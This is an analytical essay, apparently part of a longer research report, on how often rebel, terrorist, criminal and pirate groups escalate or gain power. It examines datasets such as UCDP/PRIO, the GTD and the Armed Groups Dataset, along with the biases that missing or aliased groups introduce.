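An empty record can also mean that no groups formed. Merriman reports Lewis's explanation that no rebel groups were operating in Uganda in 2020 because President Yoweri Museveni, himself a former rebel, had built an intelligence network with a representative in every village, and people had stopped trying to form them. A global dataset could have a blank entry both for a country where surveillance keeps groups from forming and for one where groups form but no reporters are there to cover them.

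Lewis then looked beyond Uganda and compiled a list of 83 armed groups that formed in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Gjerløw, reviewing her book, reports that 32% of these, or about 27 groups, appear in the UCDP/PRIO dataset. The other 56 or so are missing from the data that most studies of civil war use. Lewis could not interview people about every group in so many countries and had to rely mainly on news reports, so the regional list probably has more gaps than the Ugandan one.

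### Do 90% of terrorist groups fail within a year?

Terrorism research has a well-known figure for how many groups fail early. In a 1992 encyclopedia article, the political scientist David Rapoport wrote that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" of modern terrorist organisations "last less than a year", and that nearly half of the rest were gone by their tenth year. No global dataset of terrorist groups existed at the time.

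Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, describes how Rapoport's guess that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" do became conventional wisdom. Bruce Hoffman repeated it in *Inside Terrorism*, a standard book on the subject, and Audrey Cronin did so in a journal article, though she also suggested that it needed updating. Dozens of other works followed. Some cited Hoffman or another later writer instead of Rapoport, a few cited no source, and one changed the figure to "well over 90 percent". In 2004 Rapoport revised his article and applied the figure only to left-wing groups, but most of the scholars who quoted him did not notice.

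Phillips checked the claim against the eight largest global datasets of terrorist groups. These were his own and those of Jones and Libicki, Jodi Vittori, Brock Blomberg and colleagues, Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler, Laura Dugan, Joseph Young and Dugan, and Erin Miller. Three of them drew on the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a large record of attacks kept at the University of Maryland. The table orders the datasets from fewest groups to most. The number of failures is calculated from the percentage for all but Vittori's and Dugan's.

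| Dataset | How groups entered | Lasted one year or less |
|---|---|---|
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | RAND and Jones and Libicki's data, repeated names removed, 1970–2007 | about 152 of 586 (26%) |
| Phillips | RAND and GTD, 1987–2005 | about 177 of 633 (28%) |
| Jones and Libicki | RAND, 1968–2006 | about 162 of 648 (25%) |
| Vittori | random sample from 897 groups, mainly RAND, 1968–2007 | 59 of 100 (59%) |
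| Blomberg and colleagues | at least one transnational attack, 1968–2007 | about 947 of 1,414 (67%) |
| Dugan | linked to an attack in the GTD, 1970–2007 | 1,493 of 2,013 (74%) |
| Young and Dugan | GTD, 1970–2010 | about 1,512 of 2,223 (68%) |
| Miller | GTD, 1970–2013 | about 1,730 of 2,437 (71%) |

Phillips gives Dugan's total as 2,013 in one place and 2,103 in another, but only the smaller number fits his 74%.

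None of the datasets comes near 90%, even though Phillips counted groups that lasted exactly a year as failures and Rapoport's wording leaves them out. The mean of the eight percentages is 52%. It summarizes what researchers have found, but it is not the share of any actual set of groups, because the datasets overlap heavily and Vittori's 100 groups get the same weight as Miller's 2,437.

Rapoport's lesser-known claim, that nearly half of the groups that survive their first year are gone by their tenth, is closer to the data. The share of these survivors that failed to reach ten years was 35% in Gaibulloev and Sandler's data, 58% in Phillips's own, 62% in Jones and Libicki's and 78% in Dugan's. His later claim about left-wing groups fits the data less well. In the four datasets that record groups' goals, between 29% and 67% of left-wing groups failed in their first year. They failed more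 often than religious or ethnic groups, as Rapoport expected, but the difference was small in most of the datasets.

### Short lists and long-lived groups

First-year failure rates are much higher on longer lists. On the three lists with fewer than 700 groups, about a quarter of groups failed in their first year. On the other five, between 59% and 74% did, with a mean of 68%. Phillips thinks researchers who compile short lists probably miss small groups that did not last.

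Comparing a short list of groups with a longer one shows how large this effect could be. If Miller's dataset contained every group in Jones and Libicki's, with the same dates, it would have 1,789 additional groups, of which about 1,568 (88%) lasted a year or less. The two datasets do not match this neatly, and Miller's ends seven years later. But if most groups found only by a wider search are short-lived, a researcher who stops searching early will overrepresent long-lived groups.

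A wider search does not fully explain the difference between the two lists. Judging by Vittori's sample, about 368 of her 897 groups outlived their first year, fewer than the roughly 486 on Jones and Libicki's shorter list. Adding short-lived groups to a list cannot reduce the number of long-lived ones, so the researchers must have dated some groups differently or disagreed about which to include. Dating often requires judgement. If a group organises for five years and then carries out a single bombing, a researcher who measures its life from first attack to last will record that it lasted a day.

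Long lists also make failure look too common, because some entries are aliases of a larger organisation, cells within one, or individuals who invented a group name to claim an attack. In November 2008, for example, an unknown group called the Deccan Mujahideen claimed responsibility for the attacks in Mumbai. The attackers belonged to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani organisation that had existed since around 1990. A researcher who believed the claim would have recorded a new group that killed more than 160 people and disappeared within days.

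Aliases can noticeably raise the measured failure rate. Suppose 40 of 100 real groups fail in their first year, and 20 of the survivors each use a second name for a single attack. The dataset will have 120 entries, of which 60 are short-lived, so the measured rate rises from 40% to 50% although no additional group has failed. Gaibulloev and Sandler removed such repeated names, which is one reason their list is the shortest.

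The GTD also includes attacks by drug-trafficking organisations such as the Medellín and Cali cartels. A cartel that bombed public places for one year and otherwise kept to smuggling could look like a terrorist group that collapsed within twelve months.

The true first-year failure rate for terrorist groups is therefore probably above the 25% to 28% from the short lists, and it may be below the roughly 70% from the GTD. All of these figures cover only groups that had attacked someone or claimed to have done so, which leaves out groups that the police broke up at the planning stage.

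### Correcting for missing groups

If half of all nascent groups are unrecorded and none of the missing ones escalated, a recorded rate of 6% becomes 3%. More generally, if r is the share of recorded groups that escalated, u is the share of all groups that are unrecorded, and m is the share of those unrecorded groups that escalated, then:

true rate = (1 − u) × r + u × m

When m is zero, counting the missing groups lowers the recorded rate in proportion to their share of all groups. The table shows this adjustment for Rubin and Malone's figures.

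| Share of all pairings unrecorded | Reached 25 deaths in a year | Reached 1,000 deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 of 1,274 (20.4%) | 78 of 1,274 (6.1%) |
| A quarter | 260 of 1,699 (15.3%) | 78 of 1,699 (4.6%) |
| Half | 260 of 2,548 (10.2%) | 78 of 2,548 (3.1%) |
| Three-quarters | 260 of 5,096 (5.1%) | 78 of 5,096 (1.5%) |

The assumption that no missing group escalated is safe for a threshold of 1,000 deaths, since a group can hardly fight a war of that size without anyone reporting it. It is less safe for a threshold of 25 deaths in a remote area. If half of all groups were missing and 2% of the missing groups had reached 25 deaths, the true rate would be 11.2% instead of 10.2%.

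The same correction applies to the rate of taking power or founding a state. If 1% to 5% of recorded groups succeeded, and half of all groups are unrecorded, the range becomes 0.5% to 2.5%. The correction does not affect rates measured from a later stage. The share of pairings that went from 25 deaths to 1,000 remains 78 of 260 (30%), however many nascent groups are missing.

Nobody knows what share of groups the Armed Groups Dataset misses. In Uganda, 9 of Lewis's 16 groups (56%) are absent from UCDP/PRIO, but the Armed Groups Dataset should miss fewer because it includes groups below UCDP's threshold. Checking how many of the 16 Malone also found would give a rough estimate. The missing groups probably make the share that escalated look too high. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* notes that Malone and Lewis both relied mostly on news reports and probably undercounted groups that used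 little violence and then ended. Counting the same group under several aliases makes the share look too low, but probably by less. If a tenth of the 1,274 pairings were duplicates that never escalated, removing them would raise the share that reached 1,000 deaths only from 6.1% to 6.8%.

A second global dataset shows how much the search for small groups matters. *Using violence, seeking votes* introduced Matanock's dataset of militant groups active between 1970 and 2010, which she built to study when such groups run in elections. She defined a militant group as a nongovernmental body that uses illegal violence for stated political aims. She combined the UCDP/PRIO data with three other sources that cover lower levels of violence, and her team then checked the groups against news reports.

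The result was 752 groups. Matanock counts 312 that appear in UCDP/PRIO and 420 that fell short of its battle-death threshold, a total of 732, which leaves 20 unexplained. With either total, about 42% of her groups passed the threshold, roughly twice Rubin and Malone's 20.4%.

The two datasets cover nearly the same years and have fairly similar counts above the threshold, at 312 and 260. The counts below it differ far more, with 420 groups in Matanock's dataset and 1,014 pairings in Rubin and Malone's. Combining Matanock's 312 groups with Rubin and Malone's 1,014 pairings would put the share above the threshold at 23.5% (312 of 1,326), so most of the gap between 42% and 20% comes from how many small groups each dataset includes.

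Matanock warns that groups in countries with little news coverage may be missing from her data. When her team could not confirm a group's attacks in the news, she still kept the group if it was in UCDP/PRIO, because UCDP has more resources for searching. This rule is sensible for studying elections, but it biases a base rate towards groups that escalated, because a small group with equally poor coverage could not be included through UCDP/PRIO.

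Her data also give a rough check on how many groups took power. She records 31 instances in which a former militant group began holding elections after it seized power or after a peace agreement split the state. If each instance was a different group, that is 31 of 752 groups (4.1%), or 31 of the 1,274 on Rubin and Malone's longer list (2.4%). Both figures are within the range of 1% to 5%, although they leave out victors who never held elections, such as the Taliban in 1996.

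### Why a fuller list can give a higher rate

Lewis's regional list gives a higher base rate than the global Armed Groups Dataset, though it should give a lower one if finding more failed groups lowers the rate. About 27 of her 83 groups (32%) appear in UCDP/PRIO and so passed 25 deaths, compared with 260 of 1,274 pairings (20.4%) in the global dataset. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the exact 95% interval for 27 of 83 is about 23% to 44%, which lies above 20.4%.

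The two lists cover different kinds of groups in different places. Lewis counted only groups that set out to fight a state, in a region with many weak states and during years that included the wars in Congo. The global dataset also includes small urban militant groups in rich countries. Police could usually contain these groups, and some of them never wanted a war.

Both facts can hold at once. Suppose 100 groups form in weak states and 35 of them reach 25 deaths, while 200 form in well-policed states and 20 do. A global dataset includes every group in the well-policed states, but in the weak states it includes the 35 that escalated and only 25 of the 65 that failed.

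| Where groups formed | All groups | Groups in the global dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Weak states | 35 of 100 (35%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Well-policed states | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Both together | 55 of 300 (18%) | 55 of 260 (21%) |

The global figure of 21% is higher than the true rate of 18%. A researcher who found all 100 groups in the weak states would lower the rate for those states from 58% to 35%. But because 35% is still higher than 21%, she might wrongly conclude that the global dataset had understated the danger.

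Weak states may not be the reason for Lewis's higher figure. Lewis (2012), in *How Rebellion Begins*, argues that clandestine groups form more easily in weak states, which should produce many feeble groups and a lower rate of escalation. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* predicts that rebel groups in stronger states will be rarer but better organised from the start, and therefore quicker to reach large-scale violence. Its example is Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray in the 1970s grew out of several years of small-scale insurgency. When war broke out there again in 2020, the state was stronger, its opponents were already highly organised, and the fighting escalated quickly.

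If that argument is right, the global figure is lower mainly because it includes groups that never intended to rebel. A researcher could test this by limiting the Armed Groups Dataset to Lewis's countries and years and to groups that wanted to overthrow the state or secede from it. If her list is more complete, the restricted dataset should show a rate above 32%.

Until someone does this, the global rate of 20.4% is a poor guide to any particular group. It probably understates the chance that a new rebel band in eastern Congo will reach 25 deaths in a year, and almost certainly overstates it for a militant cell in Denmark.

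## How many gangs, cartels and pirate bands became powers

Criminal groups have no counterpart to the Armed Groups Dataset. Nobody has listed the gangs, cartels or pirate crews that formed in a region and recorded what became of each, so there is no base rate for how often a newly formed group grows into a power that threatens the state. The criminologist Malcolm Klein blamed the scarcity of research on gangs as groups on a long-standing lack of group-level data, as Ouellet, Bouchard and Charette (2019) recount in *One Gang Dies, Another Gains?*. Researchers have separate counts, each with its own rule for what to include. Together they cover tens of thousands of groups, very few of which ever forced a national policy on a government or held territory against one.

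### Street gangs

*The Gang* (Thrasher, 1927) describes 1,313 gangs that Frederic Thrasher studied in Chicago between 1923 and 1926. The Osher Map Library, which holds the map issued with the book, gives their estimated membership as 25,000, or about 19 per gang. Many were groups of boys who fought boys from the next street, and Thrasher noted that most of them broke up quickly.

Johnny Torrio and then Al Capone led the most powerful criminal organisation in Chicago during those years. It bribed police officers and politicians, and in 1924 its gunmen helped decide an election in the suburb of Cicero. It therefore reached the stage of corrupting institutions, but only local ones. It never forced a change in national policy, and a federal court sentenced Capone to prison for tax evasion in 1931. So none of the gangs in Thrasher's Chicago became powerful enough to threaten the state.

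The best-known figures for the United States as a whole come from a survey of police agencies that covers 1996 to 2012, according to the National Gang Center's *National Youth Gang Surveys and Analyses*. The Office of Justice Programs' *Highlights of the 2012 National Youth Gang Survey* (2014) reports that the last edition drew on data from 3,100 jurisdictions and estimated 30,700 gangs with 850,000 members. That is about 28 members per gang.

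Security Magazine's *US gang members expand, evolve and become more violent* reported a rival official count, which found more than 33,000 gangs and about 1.4 million members in April 2011. The two counts differ by about 7% in the number of gangs but 65% in the number of members. Police departments can often agree that a gang exists but disagree about who belongs to it, and the rival count also included prison and motorcycle gangs.

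Both figures count gangs active at one time, but a base rate requires the number that ever formed. If the number of American gangs held steady at 30,700 and gangs lasted two years on average, about 15,000 new ones would form every year, or 150,000 in a decade. If they lasted ten years on average, only about 3,000 would form each year. The survey did not follow individual gangs, so it does not show which average is closer to the truth.

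No American street gang has held territory against the United States or forced a national policy on it. Two gangs that began in Los Angeles, MS-13 and 18th Street, gained such power in El Salvador after the United States deported many of their members there. In 2012 the Salvadoran government moved imprisoned leaders of both gangs to less strict prisons, the gangs agreed to a truce, and the murder rate fell by about half. The truce later collapsed, and from 2022 the government jailed tens of thousands of suspected members.

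These two gangs belong in the numerator if the question is whether a gang founded in an American city can ever come to bargain with a national government. They would be 2 of 30,700 (0.007%) if the denominator were a single year's gangs, and many more than that must have formed in the United States over time. But they gained this power in a country with a much weaker state than the United States, so the percentage doesn't describe either country well.

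### How long gangs last

Ouellet and colleagues came closest to following criminal groups through time. They started with 261 people the Montreal police had identified as members of Haitian street gangs, then used police records to trace those people's contacts and the contacts of some of those contacts. For 2001 to 2009, this gave them 6,604 people with at least one recorded link to another person in the data, such as being arrested or stopped by police together.

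They identified groups by who had appeared with whom, rather than by gang name. They divided the nine years into three periods, drew a network of these links for each, and used an algorithm to split it into clusters of people with many links to one another and few to outsiders. A group counted as surviving into the next period if a stable set of its members appeared together again. If it split, the largest part counted as the survivor and the rest as groups that had ended.

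The algorithm found 1,025 groups. Ouellet and colleagues dropped 568 that were just pairs and 130 that first appeared in the last period, since those could not be followed into a later one. Of the remaining 327, about 262 (80%) appeared in one period, 46 (14%) in two, and 20 (6%) in all three.

The 6% is too low as a survival rate, because only groups that already existed in the first period could appear in all three. If half of the 327 existed then, the rate would be about 20 of 164 (12%). Dropping the pairs probably raises the rate, since two people who offend together seldom do so for long. Ouellet and colleagues report an average duration of 1.49 periods, but the shares above imply 1.26. Counting each group once for every period in which it appeared would give an average of about 1.5, but groups that lasted three periods would then have three times the weight of those that lasted one.

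Many of these clusters could hardly be called armed groups. The police had recorded a specific gang for 540 of the people, but those records contained only 78 gang names, compared with 327 clusters. On average, 41% of a group's offences were minor ones, such as driving infractions and breaches of probation, and 28% were violent. The typical Montreal group was therefore attempting something much more modest than building a cartel when it failed. Larger groups were more likely to last.

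The combos of Medellín seem much more durable. Blattman and colleagues used newspaper reports, police data and their own interviews to identify about 350 combos in the city and 400 in the metropolitan area. A typical one has 15 to 40 salaried members, so the city's combos employ roughly 5,000 to 14,000 people. Many have existed for decades, with younger men replacing older ones.

Different definitions explain part of the contrast with Montreal. Under the Montreal rule, a combo whose membership had completely changed between two periods would count as dead, even if it kept its name, its leader's family and its street corners. The Medellín count of 350 also has survivorship bias, because it excludes gangs that disappeared from the city in the 1980s and 1990s.

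Most combos govern to some extent. In 31% of the low- and middle-income neighbourhoods that Blattman and colleagues surveyed (about 69 of 223), residents found the combo more responsive than the state. Few have gone further. Payments to patrol officers buy some protection from arrests and seizures, but the researchers found relatively little corruption in the upper ranks of the police and the city government. In neighbouring Bello, however, organised crime appears to have captured much of the local government.

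Above Medellín's 350 or so gangs, known as combos, are roughly 17 to 19 razones, mafia-like organisations that sell them drugs wholesale. The count doesn't show whether the razones started as combos, so the 5% ratio of razones to combos is not the rate at which combos grow into razones. No combo or razón today can force a policy on the Colombian government. The Medellín cartel did so in an earlier generation, when most neighbourhoods already had gangs, but nobody has a comparable count of those gangs.

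### Most groups are small and a few are enormous

Gangs vary in size much more than an average of 19 or 28 members suggests. Of the 895 gangs whose size Thrasher recorded, 575 (64%) had 20 members or fewer, 38 (4%) had more than 100, and two had more than 500. This distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that very large cases are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as human heights do. Some gangs have ten times as many members as the average gang.

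Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist who devoted much of his life to the statistics of war, noticed that two very different sets of violent groups had the same kind of tail. Horvath and Foster, in *Stochastic models of war alliances*, describe his comparison. One set was the Chicago gangs of the 1920s. The other was the bandit raids that took place in 1935 in Manchukuo, the state that Japan had set up in Manchuria. In both, the number of cases at a given size fell in proportion to the size raised to the power 2.3:

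number of groups of size *n* ∝ 1/*n*^2.3

Under this rule, groups of 200 are about five times as rare as groups of 100, and groups of 1,000 are about 200 times as rare. The number of groups above a given size falls more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 each time the size doubles. Thrasher's figures fit this closely. He recorded 89 gangs with more than 50 members, so the rule predicts about 36 with more than 100 and 15 with more than 200, and he recorded 38 and 13.

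Richardson guessed that the shared exponent reflected a general tendency in how people band together for aggression. Two data sets are weak support for that, and they do not measure the same thing. The Manchurian figures count raids, so a band of 200 that raided ten times appears ten times, and several bands that joined forces for one raid appear as a single large group. Horvath and Foster add that neither set is accurate for small groups, which make up most of the population. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, writes that the methods and data in Richardson's wider work were neither rigorous nor comprehensive, but that his insights have endured.

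Because gang sizes have a heavy tail, a sample of gangs can mislead. A researcher who drew 50 of Thrasher's 895 gangs at random would have about an 89% chance of missing both of those with more than 500 members, and might conclude that gangs never grow that large. A historian who worked from newspaper headlines would overestimate how common such large gangs are, since those two would probably fill most of the headlines.

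If the rule held far beyond the sizes that Thrasher observed, about one gang in 10,000 would have more than 10,000 members, or about three of the 30,700 American gangs in 2012. This extrapolates from one city in the 1920s, and the tail might end well before that size because police pay more attention to large gangs. A heavy tail also does not explain why a particular gang is large, since chance alone can produce a few large groups.

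### Mexican criminal groups

Mexico has the fullest list of organisations above the level of the neighbourhood gang. In *Crime in Pieces*, the International Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, found that at least 543 armed groups operated there between mid-2009 and late 2020. Most were criminal, but some were vigilante groups and a few had more political aims.

Newspapers were a poor source for such a list, because criminals have killed many Mexican journalists and some papers avoid the subject. Crisis Group therefore took its names from Borderland Beat, a blog whose anonymous contributors follow the drug trade. An earlier version of the count, which ended in 2019, found 463 groups. Borderland Beat (2020), which reposted the results, reported that only about half of these groups had appeared in *El Universal*, one of the country's leading newspapers. A researcher who relied on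 that paper would have missed the rest, which were probably smaller and more local.

Other counts are much lower. Mexico's attorney general listed 37 criminal groups in 2019, while CIDE, a Mexican research centre, found over 150 active groups from open sources, as narcomappingmx (2022) reported on the same blog. Crisis Group found 205 active in late 2020. The highest of these totals is more than five times the lowest, although all three cover Mexico at roughly the same time.

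Crisis Group's two totals give a crude measure of turnover. If 543 groups operated at some point in those eleven years and 205 were active at the end, about 338 (62%) had stopped appearing. Some had only changed their names or merged, so fewer than 338 ended.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration recognised nine of the 543 (1.7%) as major drug-trafficking organisations. Dividing the same nine by the attorney general's 37 would give 24%. By the end of the period, at least five of the nine no longer operated as unified organisations. The Zetas, once among the most important criminal groups in Mexico, survive mainly as splinter groups.

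Many of the 543 groups grew out of other groups or were aligned with larger ones, so the 543 were not independent attempts to build a cartel. At least 107 (20%) began as splinters, which gave them experienced members and often weapons and smuggling contacts. The Knights Templar, a splinter of La Familia Michoacana, was a major trafficking organisation until local self-defence groups weakened it from 2013. Another 212 of the 534 groups outside the major nine (40%) were aligned with a larger organisation, either as local bands that it supplied or as specialised units. Excluding those 212 as parts of other groups raises the share that became major traffickers to 9 of 331 (2.7%).

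The number of groups can also rise because existing ones splinter, rather than because new ones recruit successfully. According to Crisis Group, fewer than a dozen trafficking organisations once held most of the money and firepower in Mexico, but they broke into many smaller groups after the government's offensive began in 2006. The number of active groups rose from 76 in 2010 to 205 in late 2020, partly because large organisations had split.

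The label "major" describes a group's place in the drug trade, not its power over the state, though some of these groups have shown such power. In 2019 soldiers detained a son of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the Sinaloa Cartel's former leader, and the authorities released him after a confrontation with the cartel's gunmen. Vision of Humanity's *The organised crime landscape in Mexico* describes the Jalisco New Generation Cartel as dominant in six of the country's states and significant in another 20. But dominating other criminals is different from holding territory against the army, and releasing one prisoner is a narrow concession. Nobody has applied a consistent test of state-threatening power to the 543 groups. A reasonable guess is that between one and nine would pass.

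### What the estimates of cartel size can show

*Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimates that the 150 cartels CIDE's data listed for 2020 had about 175,000 members in 2022 (range 160,000 to 185,000). The Jalisco New Generation Cartel had 17.9% of them (about 31,000) and the Sinaloa Cartel 8.9% (about 16,000). The ten largest cartels had more than half of the total, so the other 140 averaged fewer than 625 members each.

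The researchers estimated the number of cartel members with a model rather than by counting them. In the model, each cartel gains members by recruitment and loses them to arrests, killings by rivals, and internal instability that worsens as it grows. The researchers then looked for the cartel sizes that would produce the deaths and arrests in the official statistics, assuming that cartel members accounted for 10% of the deaths and disappearances and 5% of the imprisonments.

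Rojas (2023) objected to Prieto-Curiel and colleagues' estimate of cartel membership in a reply, *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law...*. He argued that once one assumes what share of cartel members die or go to prison, the homicide figures more or less determine the total. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues did vary their assumptions, but only between 40,000 and 60,000 cartel deaths over the decade, or about 8% to 12% of the total. Their range of 160,000 to 185,000 members therefore does not allow for a true share of, say, 5% or 20%.

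The concentration of members in a few cartels is not independent evidence for Richardson's rule either. An ideal distribution with his exponent would put slightly over half of all members in the largest 10 of 150 groups, close to the Mexican estimate. But Prieto-Curiel and colleagues assumed in their model that cartel sizes were heavy-tailed, so the match mostly reflects that assumption.

The model traces the same 150 cartels from 2012 to 2022, but the list comes from 2020, so it omits any cartel that existed in 2012 and collapsed before 2020. The model can therefore describe how surviving cartels might have grown, but it doesn't show how likely a cartel active in 2012 was to survive.

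### Brazil's prison factions

Two Brazilian organisations that began among prisoners now operate across most of the country. The Red Command formed in a Rio de Janeiro prison in the late 1970s, and eight prisoners founded the First Command of the Capital (PCC) in the state of São Paulo in 1993. Most other Brazilian factions remain confined to one state or a few. Published totals run to several dozen factions and vary with whether local allies of these two are counted separately.

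Two of several dozen prison gangs thus achieved national reach, but that total leaves out gangs that rivals destroyed or absorbed before anyone drew up a list. National reach is also less than the power to threaten a state. The PCC came closest to that power in May 2006, when it organised simultaneous revolts in more than 70 prisons and attacks on police across São Paulo state. More than 500 people died in about a week, many of them killed by police. The violence stopped soon after representatives of the state government met the PCC's imprisoned leader. Officials denied making a deal, and any concession came from the state government, not the national one.

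### Atlantic pirates, 1716–1726

Individual pirates are easier to count than pirate crews, because crews split, merged and changed ships. In *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* (1987), the historian Marcus Rediker used records of pirate ships and reports of crew sizes to estimate that 4,500 to 5,500 men sailed as Anglo-American pirates between 1716 and 1726. Between 1,000 and 2,400 were active at once for most of those years, and by 1726 fewer than 200 remained.

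One band of pirates claimed in 1716 that there were 30 companies like theirs, which Rediker took to mean about 2,400 men, or 80 to a crew. At that size, 4,500 to 5,500 men would fill 56 to 69 crews. The number of crews could be higher, since many men served in more than one.

The crews were also closely related. Rediker traced more than 70% of the pirates (over 3,600 men) to two lines of descent, one beginning with the captains who used the Bahamas as a base and the other with a meeting between George Lowther and Edward Low in 1722. New crews formed when an existing crew split, either because it had captured a good ship or because the men had quarrelled. As with the Mexican splinter groups, the sixty crews therefore count as far fewer than sixty independent attempts.

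Few crews lasted longer than two or three years. Samuel Bellamy's ship, the *Whydah*, sank in a storm off Cape Cod in April 1717, about two months after he captured it, and only two of the men on board survived. Edward Teach (Blackbeard) commanded his own ship for little more than a year before a naval party killed him in November 1718. Bartholomew Roberts captured several hundred vessels between 1719 and 1722, until he died fighting a British warship off West Africa. A court hanged 52 of his men. These are among the most famous captains, so the typical crew probably did worse. It may have made only one or two captures, and it left little to record.

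Many pirates gave up piracy. Benjamin Hornigold, Teach's former captain, accepted a royal pardon in 1718 and then hunted other pirates. Rediker estimated that courts hanged at least 400 men and probably 500 to 600, or about one in ten of those who took part.

Pirates dominated the harbour of Nassau in the Bahamas for about two years, but none of the crews became powerful enough to threaten a state. Britain had left almost no government there, and when a new governor arrived with warships in July 1718, most of the pirates accepted pardons and the rest fled or were too weak to resist him. They had occupied territory that a state was neglecting, which is much easier than holding it once the state wants it back.

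### Somali pirates after 2005

Somali piracy rose and fell within about ten years. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from shipping companies, attributed 111 attacks to Somali pirates in 2008, 237 in 2011, 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013. The World Bank estimated that pirates hijacked 179 ships off Somalia and the Horn of Africa between April 2005 and the end of 2012, and collected $339 million to $413 million in ransom.

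Piracy records document attacks well but are a poor guide to the number of groups. A financier on shore might pay for several crews, and a crew might disperse after one voyage, so an estimate of how many pirate groups existed would depend almost entirely on how a group is defined. Shipowners report hijackings because they need help, but nobody has a similar reason to report a crew that found no target and drowned.

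Somali pirates earned enough to buy local protection but did not become a government. In May 2010 Islamist insurgents advanced on Harardhere, one of the main pirate towns, and the pirates left without a serious fight. Naval patrols and armed guards on merchant ships later made hijacking much harder. Pirates seized another ship, a bulk carrier, in December 2023, and the Indian navy recaptured it three months later.

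### Two pirate bands that became powers

In the early nineteenth century, pirates off Guangdong province in southern China built a force larger than many navies. The historian Dian Murray, in *Pirates of the South China Coast* (1987), estimated it at 50,000 to 70,000 people at its height. For most of the eighteenth century, piracy there had been seasonal work for small gangs of fishermen, who robbed boats when the fishing was poor and then went home.

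The leaders of the Tây Sơn rebellion, who had taken over much of Vietnam, hired Chinese pirates as a navy and gave them ships, ranks and safe harbours. When the Tây Sơn fell in 1802, the pirates returned to Guangdong with more men and better weapons than any gang of fishermen before them. They fought one another at first, but in 1805 seven of their leaders, under Zheng Yi, signed an agreement that divided the pirates into fleets and set rules for sharing captures.

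Zheng Yi died in 1807, and his widow, whom historians call Zheng Yi Sao ("wife of Zheng Yi"), took command with his adopted son, Zhang Bao. The confederation sold protection to merchants, fishermen and the salt fleet, collected payments from coastal villages, and repeatedly beat the provincial navy. It broke apart when one of its fleet commanders quarrelled with Zhang Bao and surrendered to the government in early 1810. That April, Zheng Yi Sao negotiated terms under which 17,318 pirates gave up 226 ships. Most went free, and Zhang Bao became an officer in the imperial navy.

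Whether the confederation had enough power to threaten the state is debatable, since it never tried to replace the dynasty and held few places on land for long. But it controlled a stretch of coast against a major empire for several years and obtained a pardon that the government did not want to give, so it counts as a success.

The Barbarossa brothers are a clearer case, since they took over a state. Oruç and Hayreddin came from Lesbos and raided Christian shipping from North African ports, at first with permission from the ruler of Tunis, who received a share of what they took. In 1516 the people of Algiers asked Oruç to help them against a Spanish fort that controlled their harbour. He had the city's ruler killed and took power.

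Spanish troops killed Oruç in 1518. His brother Hayreddin had too few soldiers to hold Algiers alone, so he submitted to the Ottoman sultan and received about 2,000 soldiers and some artillery in return. He later lost the city, retook it, and captured the Spanish fort in 1529. The sultan made him commander of the Ottoman fleet in 1533. The state the brothers established lasted until France conquered it in 1830.

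The Guangdong confederation and Hayreddin both had help from a state, and neither grew steadily from a single small crew. The confederation united fleets that a foreign government had already armed and trained, and Hayreddin kept Algiers by joining an empire. There is no record of how many other crews in either sea had similar help and failed, so a success rate can't be calculated from the one success in each.

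### The counts side by side

The zeros in the table below are stronger evidence for some populations than for others. If Thrasher's 1,313 gangs had been independent attempts with the same chance of success, zero successes would put that chance below about 0.2% (3/1,313) with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.9% (3/327) for Montreal's 327 groups. But most of these groups never tried to challenge a government, so we can infer little from either limit about a criminal organisation that does try. Empty cells mean that no usable count exists.

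| Population | Number counted | Reached state-threatening power | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago gangs, 1923–1926 | 1,313 | 0 | Fair: one researcher's fieldwork, and many groups of boys |
| American gangs, 2012 | about 30,700 | 0 in the United States | Fair for the total, but no record of what became of each gang; two older gangs gained such power in El Salvador |
| Montreal criminal groups, 2001–2009 | 327 | 0 | Good on survival, but many clusters were not organised gangs |
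| Medellín combos, around 2019 | about 350 | 0 | Good for one city at one time; omits gangs that had already ended |
| Mexican armed groups, 2009–2020 | at least 543 | | Good on names, weak on power; nine were major traffickers |
| Brazilian prison factions | several dozen | 0 or 1 | Weak: totals disagree, and the PCC's case is disputed |
| Atlantic pirates, 1716–1726 | 4,500–5,500 men; perhaps 30 crews in 1716 | 0 | Fair for men, weak for crews |
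| Somali pirates, 2005–2012 | | 0 | Good on attacks, poor on groups |
| Guangdong pirates, around 1800–1810 | | 1 | Good on the confederation, poor on the small gangs before it |
| Mediterranean corsairs, early 1500s | | 1 | Good on the Barbarossas, poor on crews that failed |

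## What goes wrong when only escalated groups are studied

Hayreddin Barbarossa had Ottoman soldiers, and the Guangdong pirates had served a Vietnamese regime. Without a count of the failures, these two successes can't show that a state's help turns a small band into a power. The Armed Groups Dataset provides such a count for rebel and militant groups, and Rubin and Malone used it to compare groups with and without a foreign sponsor, meaning a foreign state that willingly gave a group weapons, money, training, shelter or political support.

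### Foreign sponsors

The table covers the same 1,274 pairings of a group with a target state. "Escalated" means the pairing met the conditions for a civil war, including 25 battle deaths in a year.

| | Escalated | Did not escalate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign sponsor | 169 | 159 | 328 |
| No foreign sponsor | 91 | 855 | 946 |
| All | 260 | 1,014 | 1,274 |

A researcher who studied only the 260 escalated pairings would find that 169 of them (65%) had a sponsor, but she could not tell whether sponsored groups escalated more often than unsponsored ones. She would see the same 260 cases even if 659 of the 1,014 pairings that did not escalate (also 65%) had sponsors. Sponsored and unsponsored groups would then have escalated equally often, at 20.4%.

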